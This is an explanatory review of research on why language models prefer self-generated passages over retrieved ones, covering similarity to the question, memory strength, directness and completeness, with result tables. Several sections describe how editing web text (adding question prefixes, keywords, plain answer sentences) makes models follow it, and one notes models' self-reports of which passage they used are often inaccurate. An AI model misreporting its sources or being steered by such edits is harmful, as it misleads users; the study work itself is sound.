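The overlap between authorship and belief that Żatuchin pointed out also complicates comparisons between a model's own text and other models' text. If GPT-4 prefers its own passages to Llama 2's, it may be responding to how the passages are written or to the answers they contain.

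Agreement with the closed-book answer seems to explain part of the extra preference for a model's own text, but not most of it. By Żatuchin's calculation, the average DiffGR on Natural Questions before filtering was 0.60 when models read their own wrong passages and 0.45 when they read wrong passages from the other three models, a gap of 0.15. After filtering, the averages were 0.57 and 0.47, a gap of 0.10. Each pair of models has its own set of questions, so the exact size of the change means little.

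An experiment can also separate authorship from agreement by changing what a model is told about an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final choice. In some trials Gemma's first answer stayed visible, while in others they replaced it with "xx".

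Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, with rates of 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. After advice that agreed with its hidden answer, Gemma adjusted its confidence only about 10% more than an ideal reasoner using the same probabilities would, but after opposing advice it adjusted its confidence 2.6 times as much as the ideal reasoner would.

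In this setting, a model favoured an answer because the conversation presented it as the model's own, and agreement alone had no such effect. This finding can't be assumed to apply to the conflict test, where no label identifies the author of either passage and the generated text isn't part of an earlier turn. There, the model would have to recognise its own writing from the content or style.

### How firmly a model knows the answer

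If agreement matters mainly when a model's knowledge is firm, it helps to measure firmness directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues asked each model seven paraphrases of the same question and grouped the answers that agreed. With *N*ᵢ as the number of answers in group *i*, they define memory strength as:

S = Σ (*N*ᵢ / 7) · log(*N*ᵢ / 7)

With natural logarithms, the score is 0 if all seven answers agree, about −0.41 if six agree, and about −1.95 if all seven differ. The researchers then showed each model one sentence contradicting its usual answer and had it choose one of the two answers or "Uncertain".

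All six models kept their own answers more often when memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept its answer on 50% of Natural Questions but only 13% of PopQA questions, which tend to concern less familiar subjects. ChatGPT's figures were 19% and 3%. Claude 3.5, however, kept its own answer on just 2% of Natural Questions and chose "Uncertain" on 42%.

The 50% figure for GPT-4 is relevant because Tan and colleagues also used Natural Questions. Some of the conflicts their filter removed probably involved facts that GPT-4 knew firmly. But one bare sentence is weak evidence, and a full retrieved passage might have changed GPT-4's answer more often.

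Real documents seem to be more convincing. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly and gave the models a real passage containing the right answer. Across six question sets, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. However, they were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the passage. A generated passage in the unfiltered conflict test can also contain the model's wrong answer, so agreement could well have contributed to the preference for generated passages in that test.

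Newer models also resist contradiction more on familiar facts, but for most of them this depends on how the conflict is set up. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar each fact was. In one condition, a contradicting sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn, and the next message introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the contradicting answer, in percent:

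| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, familiar facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, familiar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

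With the sentence alone, only Llama 4 Maverick resisted much more on familiar facts. After the models had stated their own answers, all except Gemini did. In a third condition, Jeripity Venkata used a single message that included a reminder of the model's earlier answer. GPT-5.5 then adopted the contradicting answer on 98.7% of familiar facts, almost the same as with no reminder. The conflict test also uses a single message, so these results give little reason to expect strong confirmation bias from GPT-5.5 there. A full passage supporting its answer might still have more effect than a short reminder.

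Other studies from 2026 find that stored knowledge influences which source a model chooses, but they differ widely on how much. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence in two languages. The models chose correctly most often when their stored knowledge was right in both languages, and least often when it was wrong in both.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models relied more on memory. Seventeen of the 31 also relied more on memory for countries that people write about more often, but Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, did not. The wording of the question could matter more than either factor. Starting the final prompt with "Of course" instead of using a plain question-and-answer format changed Qwen3 14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points.

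## Correlations between similarity to the question and preference

Agreement with the model's own answer did not explain most of the preference, so Tan and colleagues examined the passages themselves, starting with query-context similarity, which is how closely a passage resembles the question. A model that writes a passage for a question has that question in its input and tends to reuse its words, whereas a Wikipedia writer has never seen the question.

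### Measuring similarity

Tan and colleagues used two measures. Jaccard similarity counts shared words. If *A* is the set of distinct words in the question and *B* the set in a sentence, then:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

This is the number of words found in both, divided by the number found in either. It runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words).

One question asks for Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967 and mentions in brackets that Islamabad was being built. GPT-3.5's passage begins "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi." The question has 14 distinct words and the sentence has 10. They share nine, so the similarity is 9/15, or 0.60. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* gives 0.47, which matches 9/19, the result if every punctuation mark except the sentence's final full stop counts as a word. The score therefore depends on how a program splits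 the text, so scores are comparable only if the same rule is used for all of them.

Word overlap misses paraphrases. "People like foreign cars" means nearly the same as "consumers prefer imported cars", but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.14. With "people like visiting places abroad", which means something else, it is 0.29. The example comes from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, who designed a measure to handle such cases. BERTScore works as follows:

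1. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.
2. For each word in one text, a program finds the most similar word in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
3. The average of these best matches over the reference text is called recall (*R*), and the average over the text under test is called precision (*P*).
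4. The final score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but in practice scores fall in a much narrower band, so a small difference can matter. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest rescaling each score to (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score for randomly paired sentences. If *b* were 0.80, for example, scores of 0.86 and 0.90 would become 0.30 and 0.50.

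Both measures are awkward to apply to a short question and a 100-word passage. Tan and colleagues therefore scored each sentence of the passage separately and kept the highest score, reasoning that a few sentences are enough to answer most of these questions. Averaging the sentence scores gave similar results, but the difference between the two kinds of passage was smaller because most passages also contain sentences irrelevant to the question. The highest-scoring sentence may not contain the answer.

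### Generated passages are closer to the question

On the AIR half of TriviaQA, where the generated passages lead to wrong answers, these passages had an average word overlap with the question of 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the retrieved passages. The average BERTScores were 0.90 and 0.86, respectively. Passages from all four models were more similar to the questions than the retrieved ones were.

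Wrong passages can score this well because neither measure depends on whether a passage is true. Replacing "Karachi" with "Rawalpindi" would correct GPT-3.5's sentence without changing its word overlap of 0.47.

To compare the two passages for a question, Tan and colleagues defined a normalised similarity gap:

Δsim = (sim(*q*, generated) − sim(*q*, retrieved)) / (sim(*q*, generated) + sim(*q*, retrieved))

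A positive gap means that the generated passage is closer to the question, and zero means that the two are equally close. In the Pakistan example, the retrieved passage has a word overlap of 0.16, which gives:

Δsim = (0.47 − 0.16) / (0.47 + 0.16) = 0.31 / 0.63 ≈ 0.49

GPT-3.5 followed the passage that was more similar to the question, although that passage was wrong. The two passages' BERTScores are 0.93 and 0.85, and the gap between them can't be compared with a gap under the other similarity measure.

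### Whether the preference grows with the gap

For each model reading its own passages, Tan and colleagues ranked the AIR questions that remained after the closed-book filter by similarity gap. They divided the ranked questions into five equal slices and calculated the average gap and DiffGR for each. The preference for generated passages was generally stronger in slices with a larger gap. Other numbers of slices gave similar results.

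Tan and colleagues describe the preference as reduced in the slices with a small similarity gap, which implies that some of it remained. Similarity, at least as these measures capture it, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But even in a slice with a small average gap, most of the generated passages may be somewhat closer to the question than the retrieved ones, so the remaining preference does not show exactly what a model would do if the two were equally similar.

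Some of the slices are also small. GPT-3.5 had 457 filtered questions from Natural Questions, or about 91 per slice, and at that size chance alone can shift DiffGR by roughly 0.17 in either direction. GPT-4 had only 36 questions per slice on TriviaQA, where the shift can be about 0.25. The overall trend across models and question sets is better evidence than the difference between any two neighbouring slices.

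The trend also doesn't hold when comparing one question set with the other. On a subset of the AIR questions, GPT-3.5's passages had an average overlap of 0.17 on Natural Questions, against 0.12 for the retrieved ones. On TriviaQA, the averages were 0.40 and 0.18. Putting these averages into the formula gives a gap of 0.20 on Natural Questions and 0.37 on TriviaQA. But GPT-3.5's DiffGR after the closed-book filter was slightly lower on TriviaQA, at 0.63 compared with 0.68 on Natural Questions. It should have been much higher on TriviaQA if the gap drove the preference in the same way on both sets. The two sets differ in other ways, including how people wrote the questions, so this isn't a clean test. Still, it suggests that similarity is better at explaining which questions within a set show the strongest preference than how strong the preference is overall.

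### The same link among web pages

In the conflict test, the more similar passage is usually also the one that a model wrote. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied similarity without that overlap, by setting ordinary web pages against each other. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, consists of contested yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They built it as follows:

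1. GPT-4 wrote questions in 191 categories, from pharmacology to web design.
2. GPT-3.5 turned each question into statements for and against, and a Google search on each side returned up to 20 pages.
3. Claude Instant and GPT-4 judged whether each page supported "yes" or "no". The researchers kept a page only if the two models agreed.
4. A retrieval model called TAS-B picked the stretch of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each page that best matched the question. The researchers dropped pages whose best match was poor.

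They then gave a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, told it to use only the information in them, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win-rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supports. For example, a paragraph that is paired with six opposing paragraphs in both orders takes part in 12 contests, and if the model gives the answer it supports in nine of them, its win-rate is 75%. Each win-rate in the analysis is based on at least five different opposing paragraphs.

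The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models with 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna and WizardLM. Wan and colleagues compared the win-rates with several features of the paragraphs:

| Feature of the paragraph | Link with win-rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the question (TAS-B) | Strong in every model except GPT-4 |
| Longest run of words shared with the question | Positive but weaker |
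| Positive or negative sentiment | Small, varying by model |
| Readability (length of words and sentences) | None |
| Number of different words | None |

Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, also had a small link in some models.

These results support Tan and colleagues on the link between similarity to the question and preference. The models favoured paragraphs closer to the question even when the paragraphs came from web pages, so the link doesn't depend on comparing a model's text with a person's. Similarity in meaning also predicted the win-rate better than shared wording did, which suggests the models were doing more than matching words.

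The evidence that GPT-4 is an exception is weak, because its correlations come from only 38 paragraphs, while the other models had between 242 and 334. With so few paragraphs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate one. In the slicing analysis by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4 followed the same general trend as the other models.

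How Wan and colleagues selected paragraphs may also have weakened the correlations. They used TAS-B to choose the best-matching part of each page and to discard poor matches, then used the same scores to test whether similarity matters. This left out the least similar text, and a correlation usually looks weaker when one end of the range is missing.

*MillStone* (2025), a later benchmark of how readily models change their opinions, does not use ConflictingQA because the dataset's prompts may strongly bias a model's response. This bias matters less for these correlations because Wan and colleagues balanced the data so that each answer had equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing paragraphs. A general tendency to answer "yes" would therefore raise the win-rates of both groups equally.

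The questions in ConflictingQA often have no settled answer, so a model that chooses the paragraph more similar to the question isn't necessarily making a mistake. One question is whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, and one of the paragraphs discusses only xylitol. A paragraph about sweeteners in general would probably be more similar to the question, and it would also be better evidence.

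### A weaker link in fact-checking

Similarity predicts much less in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites and paired them with evidence from the web to make DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B judged each claim as true, false or neither, once without the evidence and once with it. The researchers measured how far the evidence moved the probability of each verdict, as a share of the largest possible change. They counted movement towards the evidence's position as positive and movement away from it as negative.

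On DRUID, this score correlated only weakly with the evidence's similarity to the claim. The correlation was stronger on a dataset derived from the work of Xie and colleagues, which includes many model-written passages. For supporting evidence in that dataset, word overlap with the claim predicted the score better than any other feature Hagström and colleagues tested. They contrast their results on DRUID with those of Tan and colleagues and conclude that similarity alone can't predict how models use real evidence.

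This does not refute the earlier findings, because the models saw one piece of evidence at a time. A feature may have little effect on whether a model accepts a single passage but still determine which of two conflicting passages it follows. The task also differs, since a fact-checking article often quotes a claim in order to reject it. The instructions to DRUID's annotators state that quoting a claim doesn't in itself support it. High overlap with the claim is therefore a weak sign of whether the evidence supports it.

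Some features of the source were better predictors than similarity to the question. Both models were more likely to follow evidence against a claim if it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suggest that such articles are more assertive and discuss the claim more directly. If so, directness may matter more than similarity, though the two are hard to separate in Tan and colleagues' data.

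### Directness as a rival explanation

Tan and colleagues call similarity to the question a "significant factor" in the preference. They found that the two are correlated, but passages that resemble the question also tend to state the answer more plainly, and a model might follow whichever answer is easier to find.

Both passages about Pakistan's capital illustrate this. GPT-3.5's sentence gives the dates from the question, uses the word "capital" and names a city. The retrieved passage describes something that "was first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s" and then to Islamabad. To answer from it, a model has to infer that the capital moved and that the early 1960s fall between 1959 and 1967. Tan and colleagues likewise observe that the similar passages in their examples often repeat the question's phrasing, while dissimilar ones require the reader to understand synonyms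 or draw inferences.

Research on long documents supports the idea that shared wording makes a task easier. *NoLiMa*, a benchmark from 2025, hides a relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A model can't answer by matching words, because it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Finding the answer is easier in the conflict test, because the two passages total only about 200 words and every reader had already found the right answer in the retrieved passage when it stood alone. But readers may still favor an answer they can reach without an extra step.

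Other differences could produce the same correlation. A passage cut from the middle of an article may refer to its subject as "he" or "the city", which lowers its word overlap with the question and makes it harder to understand on its own. Part of the apparent effect of similarity could then come from how the article was cut. And if a model writes more direct passages about subjects covered better in its training, the similarity gap would partly reflect how strongly the model already favors the answer. The closed-book filter reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

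If models prefer a passage simply because it resembles the question, anyone could make a web page more persuasive to them by copying likely questions into it. If they prefer it because it answers the question directly, a system could make them more likely to use retrieved passages by restating the answers in plain sentences.

Separating similarity from directness requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Tan and colleagues tried to vary similarity, but they found it hard to get models to write passages that answered the question and had low similarity to it. "Rawalpindi served as seat of government for Pakistan from 1959 to 1967" is an example of such a sentence. It answers the question almost as directly as GPT-3.5's sentence about Karachi, but it scores only 0.16 under the same counting rule that gives GPT-3.5's sentence 0.47. The retrieved passage also scores 0.16. If models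 chose Rawalpindi far more often after reading a sentence like this, directness would be the better explanation. Wan and colleagues instead edited web paragraphs to make them more similar to the question.

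## Rewriting passages to match the question

To test whether similarity itself makes a model choose a passage, researchers can vary how closely the passage matches the question and check whether the model's choice changes.

The difficulty is that an edit can bring a passage closer to a question in several ways. One of the contested questions in ConflictingQA is "Does producing bottled water use more water than the bottle contains?" An editor could change a passage's:

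- **word overlap**, by repeating words from the question, such as "bottled water"
- **explicit relevance**, by adding a statement that the passage is about this question
- **ease of extraction**, by stating the answer in one plain sentence, so that the model doesn't have to infer it

If a model chooses a passage because it shares words with the question or contains a statement that it is relevant, the model is taking a shortcut that has little to do with the evidence in the passage. But it may just be using the clearest evidence available if it chooses the passage because the answer is easy to extract. Most edits change more than one of these features.

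### Editing web pages

Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs that support "yes" and set them against paragraphs that support "no". Two of the edits add fixed text, and the model Claude Instant made the other eight. Because any change to a paragraph might affect the result, the researchers compared each edit with a control that adds "Thanks for reading!" to the end. They also measured the longest run of words that each edited paragraph shared with the question:

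| Edit | Type | What it does | Longest shared run, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | Relevance | Puts "The following text is about the question:" and the question at the start | 6.89 |
| Relevance rewrite | Relevance | Adds many keywords and emphasises sentences that answer the question | 5.08 |
| Single sentence | Relevance | Adds one sentence that makes the paragraph's answer obvious | 3.64 |
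| Keywords | Relevance | Adds sentences with keywords related to the question | 2.47 |
| More information | Style | Adds six sentences on the general topic that don't affect the answer | 2.46 |
| Contact details | Style | Adds the name and phone number of a made-up author | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | Adds references to scientific sources | 2.38 |
| Confident rewrite | Style | Makes every sentence clear and very confident | 2.17 |
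| Objective rewrite | Style | Makes the text sound more objective | 2.15 |
| Technical rewrite | Style | Uses technical language | 1.97 |

The relevance edits significantly raised the paragraphs' win-rate compared with the control, while the stylistic edits made no difference or lowered it. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references.

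The question prefix gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. It substantially raised the win-rate even though it contains no information about bottled water and doesn't make the answer easier to find. But the prefix both repeats the whole question and states that the text is relevant, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from word overlap and how much from the statement of relevance. Wan and colleagues didn't try a prefix such as "This text will help you answer", which would state relevance without repeating the question. Some of the effect could also come from position, because the prefix is at the start of the paragraph and the control sentence is at the end.

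The effect of adding keywords is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues say that increasing the overlap of word sequences can make a paragraph much more convincing, but the keyword edit hardly increased it by their own measure. It scored 2.47, compared with 2.41 for adding a phone number, which leaves the rest of the paragraph untouched and so should score close to unedited text. The keyword edit may have added single words from the question, which the measure doesn't count, or sentences closer to the question in meaning.

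The single-sentence edit makes a web paragraph most like a generated passage. For the bottled water question, the added sentence might be "Producing a single bottle of water uses more water than the bottle contains." This raises word overlap and makes the answer easier to extract. It also adds an assertion that may not have been in the paragraph, and a model could reasonably give more weight to a page with a clear position. The edit's effect can therefore be confused with the effect of the information it adds, a problem included in the checklist for experiments in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages get into AI answers.

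The stylistic rewrites have the opposite problem, because they reduced the overlap with the question. The confident, objective and technical versions all scored below 2.2, so lost similarity may explain some of their poor results. Even so, Claude Instant had instructions to make each sentence of the confident version clear and unambiguous, and this didn't help, so general clarity doesn't seem to be enough. The passage may need to answer the particular question clearly.

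### Passages written from a question and its answer

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a side experiment that replaced the whole passage. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B a question with its correct answer and asked for a 100-word passage that could be used to answer it. A reader model then saw the generated passage beside a human-written one that also contained the correct answer, and had to answer the question and name the passage it had used. The questions came from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, with 100 passages from each.

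| Reader | Chose the tailored passage, Natural Questions | Chose the tailored passage, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 57% |

With 100 passages, chance can shift these figures by 7 to 10 points in either direction. GPT-3.5's preference is clear on both sets. Llama 2's 57% is consistent with no preference, while its 38% suggests a mild preference for the human-written passages.

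Chen and colleagues found no such general preference in the main experiment, where the models paraphrased human passages without seeing the question. Length doesn't explain GPT-3.5's choices either, since the model showed no consistent preference for passages longer than 300 words.

One of the questions asks when the album *Bat Out of Hell* came out. The first sentence of the tailored passage contains five of the question's eight words and the date, September 1977. The human passage names the album and its makers in its first sentence, then gives the date in the next, which refers only to "the album" and shares one word with the question. The tailored passage therefore overlaps more with the question and has an answer that is easier to extract, and the experiment can't show which of these differences GPT-3.5 responded to.

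The difference between the readers matters because Llama 2 13B preferred generated text about as strongly as GPT-3.5 did in the conflict test. If a close match to the question were the cause in both models, Llama 2 70B should have favoured the tailored passages too. Tan and colleagues didn't test the 70B version, so it might behave differently from the smaller ones. But the result suggests that an effect found in GPT-3.5 may not hold for language models in general.

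The way Chen and colleagues measured preference may also have contributed to the difference. Both passages led to the same answer, so the researchers had to rely on the reader's own report of which one it used. Such reports can be inaccurate. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Llama 3.1 70B was given sets of about nine documents on average and asked which document's removal would change its decision the most. It was correct on only 26% of questions. Naming one of two passages is easier, but Llama 2's reports could still have been too unreliable to reveal a preference.

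Training is another possible reason for the split. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, followed small Llama and OLMo models through the stages of training. They measured the probability that a passage the model had used correctly was more similar to the question than one it hadn't, where 50% means no link. In the first stage, when models learn from example responses, the link between correct use and word overlap with the question grew in every model. Accuracy didn't improve along with it, so the models seem to have learned overlap as a shortcut.

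The next stage trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. This returned Llama 3.2 1B's sensitivity to overlap to roughly its original level but made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive. In the 8B model's training data, the average similarity score was 0.192 for preferred responses and 0.161 for rejected ones. In the 1B model's data, the averages were almost equal, at 0.158 and 0.150. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the larger gap in the 8B model's data, although the models also differ in size. A similar difference in training data could explain why GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 behaved differently, but OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check.

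### Plain statements and added detail

How easily a model can extract an answer is simpler to study when the evidence is only a sentence or two long. Li and colleagues, who measured how firmly models remember facts, also varied the style of evidence that contradicts a model's remembered answer. Their direct evidence plainly restates the contradicting answer, such as "season 4 of Chicago Fire consists of a total of 15 episodes". Their indirect evidence supports the same answer with extra details, such as the title and date of the first episode.

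The table shows how often each model adopted the contradicting answer on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Model | One direct sentence | Same sentence three times | Direct sentence and two paraphrases | Three indirect sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 94.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9 | 76.1 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| ChatGPT | 75.2 | 72.8 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
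| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 87.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 71.3 |

The last column covers slightly fewer questions because ChatGPT couldn't always write suitable indirect evidence. This makes little difference, since the results for one direct sentence on that smaller set are within four points of the first column.

For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, direct statements worked much better than indirect detail. Three direct sentences changed GPT-4's answer on 81% to 87% of questions, compared with 59% for three indirect ones. But ChatGPT and Llama 3.2 3B responded to detail almost as well as to paraphrases, and the Llama 2 models accepted nearly everything.

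Repetition can't raise similarity as Tan and colleagues measured it, because they counted only the highest-scoring sentence. Yet two more repetitions raised GPT-4's rate of adoption from 48% to 81%. A model can therefore become much more likely to adopt an answer without the passage becoming more similar to the question. Generated passages may benefit if they state their answer more than once.

Paraphrases were more effective than exact repetition in all six models. This fits the results in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, where paraphrases of a single opposing document reversed a model's initial answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for independent documents. When the answer changed, however, it took more paraphrases than independent documents on average, so each paraphrase wasn't necessarily more persuasive.

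Despite its name, the indirect evidence doesn't test whether models avoid answers they have to infer, because it had to support the contradicting answer clearly enough to pass an automatic check. The Chicago Fire example still gives the number of episodes. The retrieved passage about Pakistan's capital is more indirect. The input also contained no second passage, and a plain sentence might have a different effect when another passage contains an equally plain one.

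### Experiments on newer models

The closest recent equivalent to the edits of Wan and colleagues comes from marketing research. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, studied which of two sources a model cites first. The authors work at the software company Sprinklr, and their aim was to help companies get their pages cited. They proceeded as follows:

1. Collect 100 product reviews and replace the brand names with invented ones, so that models can't favour familiar brands.
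2. Have GPT-4o write two versions of a review that differ in one respect, with the same facts and nearly the same length.
3. Present both versions to a model as search results, in both orders, and have it answer a question with citations.
4. Record which version the model cites first.

The six models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.2. The results are odds ratios with the effect of order removed. A value of 6 means that, in a typical case, a model was six times as likely to cite the version named first in the table as the one named second. A value of 1 means no preference.

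| Difference between the two versions | Lowest odds ratio among the models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| On topic or off topic | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Key terms from the question present or missing | 6.0 | 40 |
| Confident or hedged | 2.7 | 754 |
| Claims with or without evidence | 2.1 | over 10,000 |
| Related information grouped or scattered | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Organised sections or dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |
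| Listed first or second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |

Key terms from the question had a sizeable effect, which was statistically significant in at least four of the six models. Since both versions contained the same facts, this is better evidence that word overlap matters than Wan and colleagues' keyword edit, which added whole sentences. But it doesn't fully separate overlap from relevance, because a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that never uses the words "robot vacuum" may leave a model unsure what the product is.

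Scattering related information through the text had no consistent effect, although it should make an answer harder to extract. This counts mildly against ease of extraction as an explanation, though current models can probably find a fact anywhere in a short review. Position also had a far larger effect than key terms, so a source in second place would probably lose most comparisons even if it contained the right terms.

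Two of the results seem to contradict Wan and colleagues, who found that extra confidence and scientific references didn't help. The confidence results are compatible because Wan and colleagues made ordinary text more assertive, while Vishwakarma and colleagues made it absurdly hesitant, with phrases such as "might possibly deliver cleaning". The results on evidence are harder to reconcile. Newer models may give evidence more weight, or test results and certifications may matter more in a product review. Being cited first is also different from determining a yes-or-no answer, since a model can cite one source first and still take its conclusion from the other.

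Live search engines give a rough idea of how much similarity matters outside such experiments. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected three months of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and compared pages within the same website. They scored how close each page's best paragraph was in meaning to the users' questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score went with 15.5% more citations, while the same increase in word overlap went with 9.1% more. FAQ blocks, which put questions directly beside their answers, made no significant difference.

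These are correlations, and similarity affects both which pages a search finds and what the model does with them. Chen and Koudas attribute most of the effect to the search. Among pages competing to be cited for a question, similarity explained only 0.6% of ChatGPT's choices and 2.8% of Gemini's. Those pages had all been relevant enough to be cited before, so they probably differed much less in similarity than the two passages in a conflict test.

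Another approach is to leave the correct passage unchanged and weaken the competition from other passages. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, replaced strongly competing passages with real passages that competed less, keeping the number and length of passages fixed. Exact match rose by 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, both small models. The gain can't be attributed to similarity alone, because the replacement passages may have lacked a plausible wrong answer as well as resembling the question less.

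### From edited passages to the conflict test

Editing a passage to make it more relevant to a question can cause some models to follow it, even when both passages come from the web. These experiments don't measure how much of the preference for generated context this explains, because none of them edited the passages in the conflict test.

A simple test would be to add the question prefix to the retrieved passage on AIR questions, where that passage is the correct one. If the models then followed it much more often, overlap or explicit relevance would explain a good part of the original preference. Adding a plain sentence that states the retrieved answer would test ease of extraction, but it would also raise overlap unless it avoided the question's wording. Neither edit would repair a passage that breaks off mid-sentence. Wan and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of such breaks either,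 because they cut the paragraphs for both sides from longer pages at a fixed length.

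## Cutting generated passages short to test completeness

A generated passage is usually complete, while a retrieved passage is cut off after 100 words, even mid-sentence. The most direct way to test whether this affects which passage a model prefers would be to complete the retrieved passages. Tan and colleagues tried this but found it hard to do without also changing other things, such as length. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, they instead cut the generated passages short, so that both passages in the input were incomplete.

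### Three versions of a passage

The experiment used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each reading passages that it had written itself. For every question, the model wrote one passage with a target length and another with no limit, which usually ran to more than 250 words. This gave three versions of about 100 words each:

- **Whole:** the passage written to the target length, with its own ending.
- **Sentence-cut:** the start of the longer passage, up to the end of a sentence.
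- **Cut:** the start of the longer passage, up to the exact length of the retrieved passage, even if that is in the middle of a sentence.

For the question about the Siegfried Line, all three versions open with the same wrong answer, that the Allies called it the Westwall. The cut version breaks off mid-sentence after "other defensive structures, strategically positioned". The sentence-cut version has the same text but finishes the sentence with "to impede any potential invasion from the west." The whole version is a different text, which concludes properly by saying that the Allies recognised how formidable the barrier was and "thus referred to it as the Westwall", while the Germans named it after the mythical hero Siegfried.

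| Version | Sentence completeness | Semantic completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence-cut | Yes | No |
| Cut | No | No |
| Retrieved passage | No | No |

The sentence-cut and cut versions differ only in how the last sentence ends, so comparing them isolates sentence completeness. Comparing the whole version with the sentence-cut version tests semantic completeness, because both end with a full stop but only the whole version is a finished text. Tan and colleagues describe a finished text as having the full structure of an article, with an introduction, a discussion and a conclusion.

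### How much the preference fell

The next table gives DiffGR on the AIR half of the dataset, where the generated passage is always wrong. It covers only the questions that remained after the closed-book filter. The last column gives the drop from the whole version to the sentence-cut version, as a share of the whole version's score.

| Reader and question set | Cases | Whole | Sentence-cut | Cut | Fall |
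|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 323 | 0.752 | 0.486 | 0.479 | 35% |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 632 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.220 | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 181 | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 9% |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 702 | 0.621 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 55% |

Sentence completeness has little effect here. The last two versions differ by at most 0.035, which is less than two percentage points in the generated passage's share of the decided cases.

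Semantic completeness appears to matter much more, at least for Llama 2 13B. On Natural Questions, the model followed the whole passage in 80% of decided cases and the sentence-cut passage in 63%. Its figures on TriviaQA were almost the same. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 88% to 74% on Natural Questions but only from 82% to 79% on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA drop is about five answers out of 181 and could easily be chance.

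It isn't clear why cutting passages short barely affected GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Its passages there shared far more words with the question than those in the other three rows. An opening sentence that closely mirrors the question may be persuasive enough that the ending adds little, but this is a guess.

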